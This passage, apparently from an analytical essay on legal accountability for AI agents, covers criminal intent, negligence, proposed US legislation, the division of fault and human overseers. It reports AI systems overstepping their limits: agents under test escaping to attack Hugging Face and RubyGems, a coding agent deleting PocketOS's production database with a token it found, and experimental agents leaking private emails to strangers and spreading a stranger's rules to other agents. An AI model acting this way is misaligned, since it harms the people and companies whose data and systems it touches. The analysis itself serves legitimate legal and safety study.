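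Prosecutors could try to show that the agents themselves had intent. The first lawsuit over the attack quotes a finding that some agents' written reasoning described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". A jury would find such a note damning if an employee had written it. American companies can be guilty of federal crimes because courts attribute to them what their employees do and intend at work. But an AI agent is not an employee, and no court has ruled that it can have intent. Cohen and colleagues note that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion.

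According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm warned a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit the hacking laws. He still saw a place for criminal law, but was more hopeful about civil law, including consumer protection rules and state tort law, which judges have adapted to new situations for centuries.

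LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm also suggested changes to the law, including letting people sue AI developers and deployers under the CFAA when an agent commits a cyberattack. The Act already lets victims sue, but only over a violation of the Act, so they face the same problem with intent as a prosecutor. A new right to sue would help them only if Congress relaxed the intent requirement for AI agents.

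Gabriel Weil has warned that perhaps no one could be liable when an AI agent does something that would be a crime if a human did it. His warning is therefore plausible for the federal offence of hacking, but a victim who could show carelessness and a recoverable loss might still win an ordinary negligence claim.

In June, a month before the intrusions, President Trump had ordered the attorney general to prioritize cases against anyone who "utilizes AI" to access a computer illegally. That wording fits a criminal who deliberately uses an agent to break in, but not a laboratory whose agents escape from a test.

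### What followed

No criminal charge over the Hugging Face attack had become public by early December 2026. Others had brought civil cases by then, but Hugging Face had not. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the records of what its agents had done and to make a $100 million commitment.

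A New York nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), filed the first suit on 29 September. It asked a California court to forbid OpenAI from entering other people's computers without permission, directly or through AI agents, and sought no damages. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit". LASST was not the victim of the attack, so it has to show some injury of its own. It says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing people about the incident instead of doing other work.

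In its lawsuit against OpenAI, LASST relies on California's hacking law, which makes it illegal to access a computer "knowingly and without permission", or to cause someone else to do so. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST also cites a new California law that stops defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy. But that law does not establish that OpenAI acted knowingly, so OpenAI can still deny that it knew its agents would enter Hugging Face's systems.

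LASST argues that OpenAI did know, or knew enough. Its complaint says that OpenAI discovered a compromised part of the test environment, took it offline on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later, shortly before the attack. If a court accepts this, OpenAI will struggle to argue that the escape was a complete surprise. But OpenAI could have known that the agents had misused a tool inside the test without knowing that they would attack another company.

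California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of misleading people about its safety practices and of creating a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with rights that the whole community shares. Under the state's unfair competition law, he can prove that a business practice was deceptive without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone. In *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, Huo (2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Negligence also depends on whether harm was foreseeable, so the state does not need to prove that anyone at OpenAI wanted the break-in.

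*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. This may be a fair complaint about the choice of defendant, but it is an awkward defence because it implies that OpenAI knew about the problem too.

The financial penalties could be small. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If the court counted 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000, but the total could be much higher if the court counted the people misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices and change how it works, which would probably cost more.

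The dispute also concerns accountability in Bovens's sense. By the state's count, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company answered an earlier subpoena mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents. Investigators in Alabama and Delaware have also issued subpoenas. None of these investigators has to prove intent before asking questions, so a company can be accountable for an attack long before anyone establishes whether it committed an offence.

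### Judging the people by objective standards

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that the law should stop looking for intentions in AI systems. They describe AI programs as something like agents that act for people and create risks but intend nothing. Because the programs are not responsible actors, Ayres and Balkin argue, the law should judge the people and companies that design, deploy and use them. It should do so by objective standards, which depend on what a reasonable person would have done, not on what the defendant was thinking.

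A court can require reasonable care or impose strict liability. It can also presume that people intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what they do, given what they know.

Ayres and Balkin's main example is defamation. An American politician who sues a newspaper must prove "actual malice", meaning that the writer knew the story was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A language model doesn't know or disregard anything in the legal sense, so applying this rule literally could protect every falsehood it generates about a public figure. They point out that the rule exists so that people aren't afraid to discuss public affairs, and a program cannot be afraid. They would treat the model more like a defective product and ask whether the companies behind it took reasonable steps, such as filtering its output.

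The argument draws conclusions about the makers too quickly from facts about the program. A developer can fear lawsuits even though a program cannot, and might respond by making the model refuse to discuss any politician's alleged crimes. Readers would then lose some true information along with the false. Still, the developer could argue that a blunter filter would do more harm than good, and a court could consider that when deciding what was reasonable. A rule requiring malice would be of little use to a politician's lawyer, because no machine can ever act with malice.

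An objective standard would help the bakery, whose claim for deceit fails because no human knew about the lie. A court would instead ask whether the software firm and the café chain took reasonable steps to stop an agent from inventing quotes. This is nearly the same test as in negligence, and it would leave the same gap. Suppliers harmed by the 20 lies that remain in the earlier calculation, after all worthwhile care, would still receive no compensation unless the law imposed strict liability.

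Objective standards are harder to use in criminal cases. In 1979 the US Supreme Court reversed a homicide conviction because the judge had told jurors that the law presumes a person intends the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts. The jurors might have thought this relieved the prosecution of its duty to prove intent. A prosecutor therefore could not use such a presumption to supply the intention missing from the Hugging Face case. To cover such a case, Congress would have to write an offence that did not require intention.

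### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed such an offence in the AI Agent Accountability Act. At the hearing where Ohm testified, Hawley argued that AI agents are products, and that those who make one recklessly should be held responsible for the damage. Roll Call reports that the bill would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Reports from early October differ on whether the senators had formally introduced the bill or only announced it, and Congress has not enacted it.

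The bill would amend the CFAA and impose civil and criminal liability. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. Murphy said executives could go to prison.

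Hawley's phrase "reckless design" makes the developer's offence sound narrower than it is. The offence also covers a developer who should have known about a danger but did not, which is negligence rather than recklessness. The developer also needs to know only what the agent can do, not what it is likely to do. Laboratories test their models for hacking ability and often publish the results, so prosecutors would seldom have trouble proving that knowledge. Most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, and a jury would weigh the burden of precautions against the losses they would prevent, as Hand did in the barge case.

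That would solve the intent problem for cases like OpenAI's, but it would also threaten people with prison for a misjudgement. Criminal law sometimes punishes negligence, mostly when it is extreme and someone has died. Laboratories and their critics still disagree about what reasonable containment of a capable model looks like, and an engineer could follow one year's best practice only for a jury to consider it inadequate the next. In those circumstances, a fine or a damages award is easier to justify than a prison sentence.

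### Recklessness still requires a known risk

The other possibility is to make recklessness the test throughout, as Hawley's own description suggests. This would be fairer to defendants, because nobody is reckless about a danger they never thought of. For the same reason, it would miss the kind of harm that worried Matthias, where a system does something its makers had not considered.

In the July cases, the evidence that OpenAI knew the risk depends partly on when it discovered the earlier incidents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, notes that some of the earlier attacks came to light only after July, including one in May on RubyGems, a site that distributes software. The total of more than 80 losses of control is therefore weaker evidence of knowledge than it seems. An incident that the company discovered afterwards proves that the danger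 existed, but not that anyone was ignoring it when the tests resumed. LASST's allegation about 5 July is stronger evidence, because it concerns something OpenAI had already found.

Anthropic would have a better defence against a claim of recklessness. If its staff believed that the test environments had no internet connection, they may have been careless not to check, but they were not reckless, because they did not consciously take the risk that models would use one.

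A recklessness rule also gives companies a reason not to monitor their AI agents. A laboratory that reads its agents' records every day will learn of many near misses, and each could later help prove that it knew of the risk. A competitor that reads none can say it didn't know. American courts treat "wilful blindness" as knowledge, but only when someone already suspected the truth and deliberately avoided confirming it. The "should have known" test for developers removes most of the advantage of ignorance. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce safeguards, the risk assessment behind it and who approved it. Such a record can show that the company took care, but it also shows which employees knew about the danger.

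After July 2026, no major laboratory can plausibly say its staff never thought that an agent under test might attack an outside company. But the Hawley and Murphy bill covers only hacking, so it would not help the bakery. To win a claim for deceit, the bakery would still need to show that a human had the required state of mind. A manager at the software firm who had read the published tests and let the agent keep writing to suppliers unchecked might come close to meeting that requirement, but a colleague who had never read them would not.

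## Dividing accountability among developers, deployers and users

Suppose a manager at the software firm has read the tests in which the model invented competitors' quotes, but has no authority to change the purchasing agent. An engineer at the same firm could change it in an afternoon but has never seen the tests. The café chain assumes both have done their jobs. All three contributed to the lie told to the bakery, and each can truthfully say somebody else knew more or could have done more.

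The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about government, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. Several people deserve some of the blame, unlike in a responsibility gap, where nobody does, but it is hard to work out how much each deserves and to prove it.

### Excuses that work for everyone

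People often respond to the problem by blaming only the organisation. Thompson objects in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) that this treats all the organisation's members as equally guilty or equally innocent. He thinks investigators can trace responsibility to individuals much further than they usually try to, provided they reject some familiar excuses.

One excuse is "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". In a large organisation this is often true. But anyone who accepts it from one official must accept it from every other official who could say the same, and then nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, supposing nobody else had been ready to do the same thing. A laboratory makes the same excuse when it defends releasing an unreliable model by saying that a competitor was about to release one.

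He also recommends describing the harm narrowly. It may be impossible to name anyone who caused the environmental damage from the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, but particular people failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well.

Some failures still stem from the organisation's structure. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) observes that people who knew about a defect may have lacked the power to fix it, while those with the power may not have known. He proposes appointing named people to monitor and change the structure, so that everyone knows whom to blame next time. These people need both independence and inside knowledge, which are hard to combine because insiders learn most from colleagues they have befriended.

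Thompson criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for declining to blame individuals. The commission reported that "information was not shared" without saying who had failed to share it, which left reformers unsure whose job to redesign. Thompson's criticism is compatible with Toyota's success in no longer punishing workers for mistakes, because a company can find out who made a mistake without punishing that person.

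### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the one its customers were using. The agent was Cursor, made by Anysphere, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane writes that the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. When a login credential did not match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It found the access token it needed, which works like a password for programs, in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage web addresses. The deletion took nine seconds, and the backups seemed to have been erased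 too.

The next morning, drivers arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. By 27 April Railway had recovered the data.

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and put off the question of Anthropic's responsibility. He had paid for a leading model and given it safety rules, and Cursor advertised "Destructive Guardrails" against this kind of action. When he asked the agent to explain the deletion, it wrote "I violated every principle I was given". Crane called this a confession, but a model composes such an explanation afterward, so it is weak evidence of the cause. The rule the agent quoted at greatest length was about git, a system for storing versions of code, and did not mention databases.

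Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He wrote that Railway's API, through which programs send it commands, carried out the command because the token was valid, as it would have for any customer's script. He said that Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace or project, but conceded that its set-up process did not make the choice obvious. By his description, those narrower tokens limit which projects a program can reach but not what it can do there. Such a token, made for managing the live service's web addresses, might therefore still have been able to delete the live database.

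After a company got back the database that an AI agent had deleted, Tom's Hardware reported that it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026).

| Party | Choices that contributed | Public response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (model maker) | Sold a model that would delete a volume without being asked | None seen by the time of the recovery |
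| Anysphere (tool maker) | Advertised guardrails that did not stop the command | None seen by the time of the recovery |
| Railway (cloud provider) | Let programs delete data at once, without confirmation; let a token for web addresses open the whole account | Said it had obeyed a valid request; admitted that its token choices were unclear; made deletions reversible |
| PocketOS (customer) | Left a powerful token where the agent could find it; had no recent backup elsewhere | Said it had not known what the token could do; blamed Cursor and Railway |

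If any one of these choices had not been made, the data would probably have survived or been easy to restore, so we cannot divide the fault by causation. It is more helpful to ask who could have foreseen the loss and how easily they could have prevented it. Railway already let people who deleted a volume through its website undo the deletion within 48 hours. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer lost a database through the API. In Railway's support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee told that customer that such deletions were immediate and permanent, as the documentation warned. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that the 48-hour window now also covered the API.

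Learned Hand's test, which weighs the burden of a precaution against the loss it would prevent, counts heavily against Railway. Railway knew about the danger and removed it within a week, using a feature it had already built. PocketOS was also careless, because it had access to the documentation and a separate backup would have been cheap. The case against Anthropic is harder to assess without knowing how often the model does such things and whether better training would have prevented it.

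Classifying parties as developers or deployers can leave out one with a large share of the fault. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* (2026) lists Cursor, Anysphere and Anthropic as the alleged developers, and PocketOS and Crane as the deployers. Railway fits neither category, and the entry mentions its API only as one of the systems involved.

### Agents that serve owners and strangers

At PocketOS, nobody disputed who the agent was working for. That became unclear in an experiment that Shapira, Wendler and colleagues published in February 2026 as *Agents of Chaos*. They gave six agents email accounts, file storage, a shared chat server and the ability to run commands, then invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them over two weeks. Each agent had an owner, but other people could write to it too.

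The agents did most of what strangers asked unless a request looked clearly harmful. One researcher said he had a deadline and got an agent called Ash to give him a list of 124 emails and the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number contained in an email, but sent it when the researcher asked for the whole email.

Ash also agreed to keep another stranger's fictional password secret. She then asked it to delete the email containing the password, but it had no tool to do so. Ash offered to reset the whole email account instead. After she confirmed, it wiped its own email set-up, which had taken its owner a long time to install, but the email was still in the online mailbox.

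Shapira and colleagues looked for weaknesses in early-stage software and did not measure how often they occur. But they trace part of the problem to the design of language models. The model receives the owner's instructions and a stranger's email as one stream of text, so a stranger can imitate a line stating who the owner is. The agents also had no reliable way to represent whom they served and what they owed to everyone else. They tended to satisfy whoever had written most recently, urgently or forcefully.

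Shapira and colleagues list five parties that might be responsible for the loss of Ash's email: the stranger, the agent, the owner who had not restricted access, the developers of the agent software, and the model's provider. They do not choose among them, partly because psychologists, philosophers and lawyers ask different questions about blame, and partly because current agents cannot reliably verify who is giving them orders. The facts needed to establish who had authority over the agent are therefore often missing.

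In this case, though, the chat records show who asked for the reset and who confirmed it. In an ordinary office, the stranger would be the first person to question, and the owner would be next, for letting strangers give the agent orders. This is a fairly easy problem of many hands, but it would have been much harder if the stranger had used a false name.

### Agents that pass work to other agents

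A stranger's influence can also spread from one agent to another. In another of Shapira and colleagues' cases, a researcher persuaded an agent to store a link to a "constitution", a set of rules that he could keep editing. The agent then sent the link to a second agent, unprompted. Someone who had never written to the second agent could therefore have harmed its owner.

Contact between agents can also make them more careful. One agent warned another that a researcher was probing both their file systems, and the second said it would stop complying. But agents can agree without checking independently. Two agents correctly judged an email to be fraudulent, but both had relied on the chat account that the sender claimed to have taken over.

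Suppose the café chain's purchasing agent asks a price-research agent, run by another company, what a rival bakery would charge. The research agent replies with a guess, labeled as an estimate. The purchasing agent drops the label and tells the bakery that the rival has made an offer. The research company can say its answer was honest, and the software firm can say its agent relied on a specialist.

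A record of the message between the two agents would settle most of this by showing where the label disappeared. Without one, the bakery would have to prove what passed between two systems it has never seen. The relationship between the companies also matters, because an employer is not usually vicariously liable for the wrongs of independent contractors. A chain that hires another company's agent for each task might therefore try to present the agent as a contractor.

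### Duties set by law and by contract

Legislators can reduce these disputes by setting each party's duties in advance. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the provider must manage risks, write instructions and design the system to keep logs and allow human oversight. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation and keep the logs for at least six months. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, so it cannot blame the original provider for those changes.

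This division makes it easier to show who failed to do what, but it would have helped little at PocketOS. Ordinary coding and purchasing agents are not usually classed as high-risk. Anthropic, as the maker of a general-purpose model, has separate duties, including giving information to companies that build on the model. Railway was neither the provider nor the deployer of the coding agent. The Act also relies mainly on regulators and fines, and does not say who must compensate a victim. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025.

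Companies divide losses among themselves by contract. A software supplier commonly caps its liability at the fees the customer paid over the past year and excludes lost profits. It may also require an indemnity, which is the customer's promise to cover claims that others bring against the supplier.

Contracts can leave a loss with whoever had the least bargaining power. Suppose the café chain pays the software firm $12,000 a year, and their contract caps the firm's liability at that amount. If the bakery wins $90,000 from the chain, the chain must bear at least $78,000 of it, even if the firm was mostly at fault. If the laboratory's contract with the firm excludes such losses, the laboratory pays nothing.

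One argument for these caps is that a supplier that charges $12,000 cannot insure every customer's business, and customers often know better than the supplier does how much they stand to lose. PocketOS, for example, knew how much its booking data mattered and could have stored a copy elsewhere. The argument is weaker when only the supplier knows how often its agent misbehaves.

A contract also does not bind people who never agreed to it. The bakery could still sue the software firm directly if a court found that the firm owed it a duty of care. Under the EU's new product liability directive, a manufacturer cannot use contract terms to limit what it owes an injured person.

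### When one party cannot pay

In a hypothetical case, a business loses $1 million through no fault of its own. A court finds a laboratory 50 per cent responsible, the start-up that built the agent 30 per cent and a cloud provider 20 per cent. The start-up is insolvent and has no assets.

Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. The victim collects $500,000 from the laboratory and $200,000 from the cloud provider, and loses the remaining $300,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can demand the full $1 million from either solvent company, which can then ask the other for a contribution.

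How the two companies share the missing $300,000 depends on local law. A court may split it five to two, in proportion to their fault. Elsewhere, the company that paid the victim may recover only the other's original share and have to bear the whole shortfall itself.

| Who bears the loss | Several liability | Joint and several, shortfall split five to two | Joint and several, cloud provider pays first and bears the shortfall |
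|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory (50%) | $500,000 | $714,286 | $500,000 |
| Start-up (30%, insolvent) | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Cloud provider (20%) | $200,000 | $285,714 | $500,000 |
| Victim | $300,000 | $0 | $0 |

Several liability leaves $300,000 of the loss with the victim, the only party that did nothing wrong. The laboratory and the cloud provider could have asked whether the start-up was insured before doing business with it, but the victim had no chance to. That is a good reason to prefer joint liability with a proportional split for AI agents, which small companies often build on large companies' models. The result in the last column still looks harsh, because the cloud provider pays half the loss for a fifth of the fault. Critics add that joint liability encourages claimants to pursue whichever rich company was slightly careless, and many American states have restricted it since the 1980s.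 The case for it is also weaker when the victim was itself careless, as PocketOS was, and courts usually reduce such a victim's damages.

Under joint liability, the victim must still connect each defendant to the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion and a pellet hit him in the eye, but he could not show which of them had fired it. California's highest court required each hunter to prove that the pellet was not his, and held both liable when neither could. A court could treat two AI companies the same way if both had been careless and neither had kept records of what their agents told each other.

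### An impossibility theorem

All these tools assume that the responsibility for a harm can be divided among the parties. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, published in April, present a theorem that this is sometimes impossible when people and AI agents act together. They require a fair division to satisfy four axioms:

- **Attributability:** only those who causally affected the outcome have a share.
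- **Foreseeability bound:** nobody's share exceeds the probability with which they could have foreseen the outcome.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one party has a share above some minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies to feedback loops that include both people and AI agents, for example when traders react to a trading agent and the agent adapts to their reactions. Tibebu and Shemtaga score each AI agent's autonomy between 0 and 1 by multiplying the fraction of its behaviour that falls outside human approval by the degree to which its beliefs are independent of its supervisor's.

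Let *n* be the number of members in the smallest such loop, and Λ the lowest autonomy score among the AI agents in loops of this kind. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, and that no member can foresee these with a probability above 1 − Λ. No member's share can then exceed 1 − Λ either, so all the shares together come to at most *n*(1 − Λ). Completeness requires them to reach 1, which is impossible if

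Λ > 1 − 1/*n*.

This threshold, called the "accountability horizon", is about 0.67 in a loop of three members. If Λ is 0.7, each member can have at most 0.3 of the responsibility. The three shares total at most 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. More audits cannot help unless they also reduce the agents' autonomy. Tibebu and Shemtaga modelled an imaginary hospital system that scored 0.175, far below the threshold, and a trading system that scored 0.621, just below it. They also simulated 3,000 invented groups, which tests whether the model is consistent but not whether it describes real companies.

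The foreseeability bound is the weakest of the axioms. Suppose a drunk driver has a one in a thousand chance of killing someone on the way home, and he kills someone. Under the bound, he could have at most a thousandth of the responsibility, so completeness would fail even with no AI involved. Tibebu and Shemtaga's proof that a fair division exists below the threshold avoids this only by assuming that the parties' chances of foreseeing the outcome add up to at least 1, which is untrue of most accidents.

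The limit of 1 − Λ on foresight is also doubtful. An owner who knows that her agent deletes something important in half its runs can predict a deletion with 50 per cent confidence, even if she cannot follow its reasoning and approves none of its actions. But if the agent's autonomy score, Λ, is 1, the formula would put her foresight at zero.

The theorem also has little bearing on the developers whom victims usually want to sue. It concerns outcomes that, by definition, nobody outside the loop affects, whereas a laboratory affects what its model does by training and releasing it. The theorem's framework also lets AI agents have shares of responsibility. In a loop of one person and two AI agents with Λ at 0.6, a division that satisfies the axioms may exist, but the person can have at most 0.4 of the responsibility, and the rest would go to software that cannot pay or answer questions.

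Real institutions need some of these axioms for some purposes. Attributability is necessary for blame but not for compensation, since an insurer or an employer may fairly pay for harm it did not cause. Blame also requires foresight, but that requirement does not limit anyone's share of the blame to a probability. Institutions need non-vacuity most, because if a thousand contributors each have a thousandth of the responsibility, nobody has much reason to explain what happened or prevent it from happening again.

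Completeness makes sense for money, because every dollar of a loss falls on somebody, even if only the victim. Blame has no fixed total to divide. If two guards both ignore a fire alarm, each may be fully to blame. Joint and several liability also breaks the completeness rule until the victim is paid, because each defendant owes the whole amount.

Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that an organisation above the threshold must make its agents less autonomous, leave some responsibility unassigned, or assign responsibility to people who did not cause or foresee the harm. Their example of the last option is naming one human overseer, which costs a company much less than redesigning its agents.

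## Overseers who are blamed but cannot control the system

When a company names a human overseer for its AI system, people know whom to question if something goes wrong. The overseer has a name, a job and an address, so the conditions of identity and reach hold. Whether the conditions of control and foresight also hold depends on what she can see, how long she has to react and whether she can stop the system, and her employer usually decides these things.

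### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish applies the image to a person who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having only limited control over the system. A moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of her two main cases is the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down in March 1979. A relief valve had stuck open and was draining cooling water. A worker had also left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had to infer the water level from a tank that stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging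 that set off the accident. Within two weeks, a Los Angeles Times headline blamed the accident "Primarily on Human Error".

Her other case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose until the plane stalled. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the warning started again. Airbus knew these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this plane still had the old ones. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion.

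Two accidents chosen to illustrate an idea can't show how common the pattern is, and Elish gives a counterexample. When the Therac-25 radiation machine overdosed patients, the press blamed the computer. By then, months of inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault, and the technicians could not have seen the malfunction. She expects crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents. Psychologists have also run experiments on how people blame drivers who share control with a machine.

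The operators in Elish's main cases made serious mistakes. The Air France pilots had enough height and time to recover, although French investigators listed insufficient training among the causes of the crash. Elish argues that these operators took too large a share of the blame, which is compatible with their deserving some of it.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed. The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.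 The NTSB does not assign legal blame.

The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and did not predict her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a crash was imminent. Uber had designed it not to use emergency braking when that could only make a crash less severe, so any emergency response was left to Vasquez.

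Vasquez had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. According to Fox News, her lawyers said she had been looking at Uber's messaging app for employees while the show played. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

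Uber had also made such a crash more likely. It had switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with that braking on. The car missed her in 17 and slowed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars.

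Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones and dismissed nine. The company therefore had good reason to expect that an operator alone in a car might look at a phone.

The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. The county prosecutor who reviewed the evidence found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber (Polk, 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020 (*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised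 probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

Vasquez fits Elish's description only in part. She had a brake pedal and a clear view, and she broke a rule she knew about, so it was fair to blame her. It is harder to defend the fact that only she was prosecuted. Uber had more control over the risk than she did, as its changes showed when it resumed testing nine months later. It put a second operator back in each car, kept Volvo's braking on, installed an alarm for drivers who looked away, and cut its top test speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour.

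### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury can divide fault between the driver and the carmaker, but a prosecutor has to decide separately whether to charge each of them. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot can steer and control the car's speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and drove through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. His car hit a parked SUV, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

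Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. McGee admitted he had not been driving safely, and he had already settled with the victims. But he also testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision, and the judge cited this testimony when she let the case go to trial (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). The victims' side argued that Tesla should have prevented Autopilot from running on roads it was not designed for, monitored drivers with a camera, and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane.

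In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million, and Tesla owed only its share of that amount, as happens under several liability.

| Part of the award against Tesla | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides's estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages, meant to punish and deter | $200 million |
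| Total | about $243 million |

In February 2026, the judge refused to overturn the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla's appeal is pending before the Eleventh Circuit, the region's federal appeals court. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked that court to throw out the judgment or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). That limit would reduce the total to about $170 million.

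In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups supporting Tesla argue that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the driver-assistance features. The groups also warn that manufacturers will abandon new safety technology if they must pay whenever somebody misuses it. The accelerator point is serious because it raises doubt about whether better technology would have saved Benavides. The suggestion that McGee's misuse was extraordinary is weaker, because in 2017, after investigating an earlier fatal crash, the NTSB had asked Tesla and five other carmakers to develop better ways of detecting inattentive drivers.

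If McGee had died instead, the same division of fault could have left Tesla paying nothing, because in most American states injured people who are mainly at fault recover no compensation. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. In such a case, the driver's family could bear the whole loss even if a jury found the company a third responsible.

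### Why people supervise machines badly

McGee and Vasquez both stopped paying attention to a machine that usually worked. Researchers call this automation complacency, and the NTSB cites evidence of it among air traffic controllers, pilots and a ship's crew. People are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare. Improving a system can therefore make its overseer less reliable, although the two together may still be safer than before.

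A similar problem arises when a machine gives advice instead of driving a car. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Walton (2026), in *The Decision No One Authored*, cites research in which people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. Walton adds that relying on a system with a good record is often reasonable. A doctor who has seen a program get 500 scans right has good evidence for trusting it on the next one, even though it may get that one wrong.

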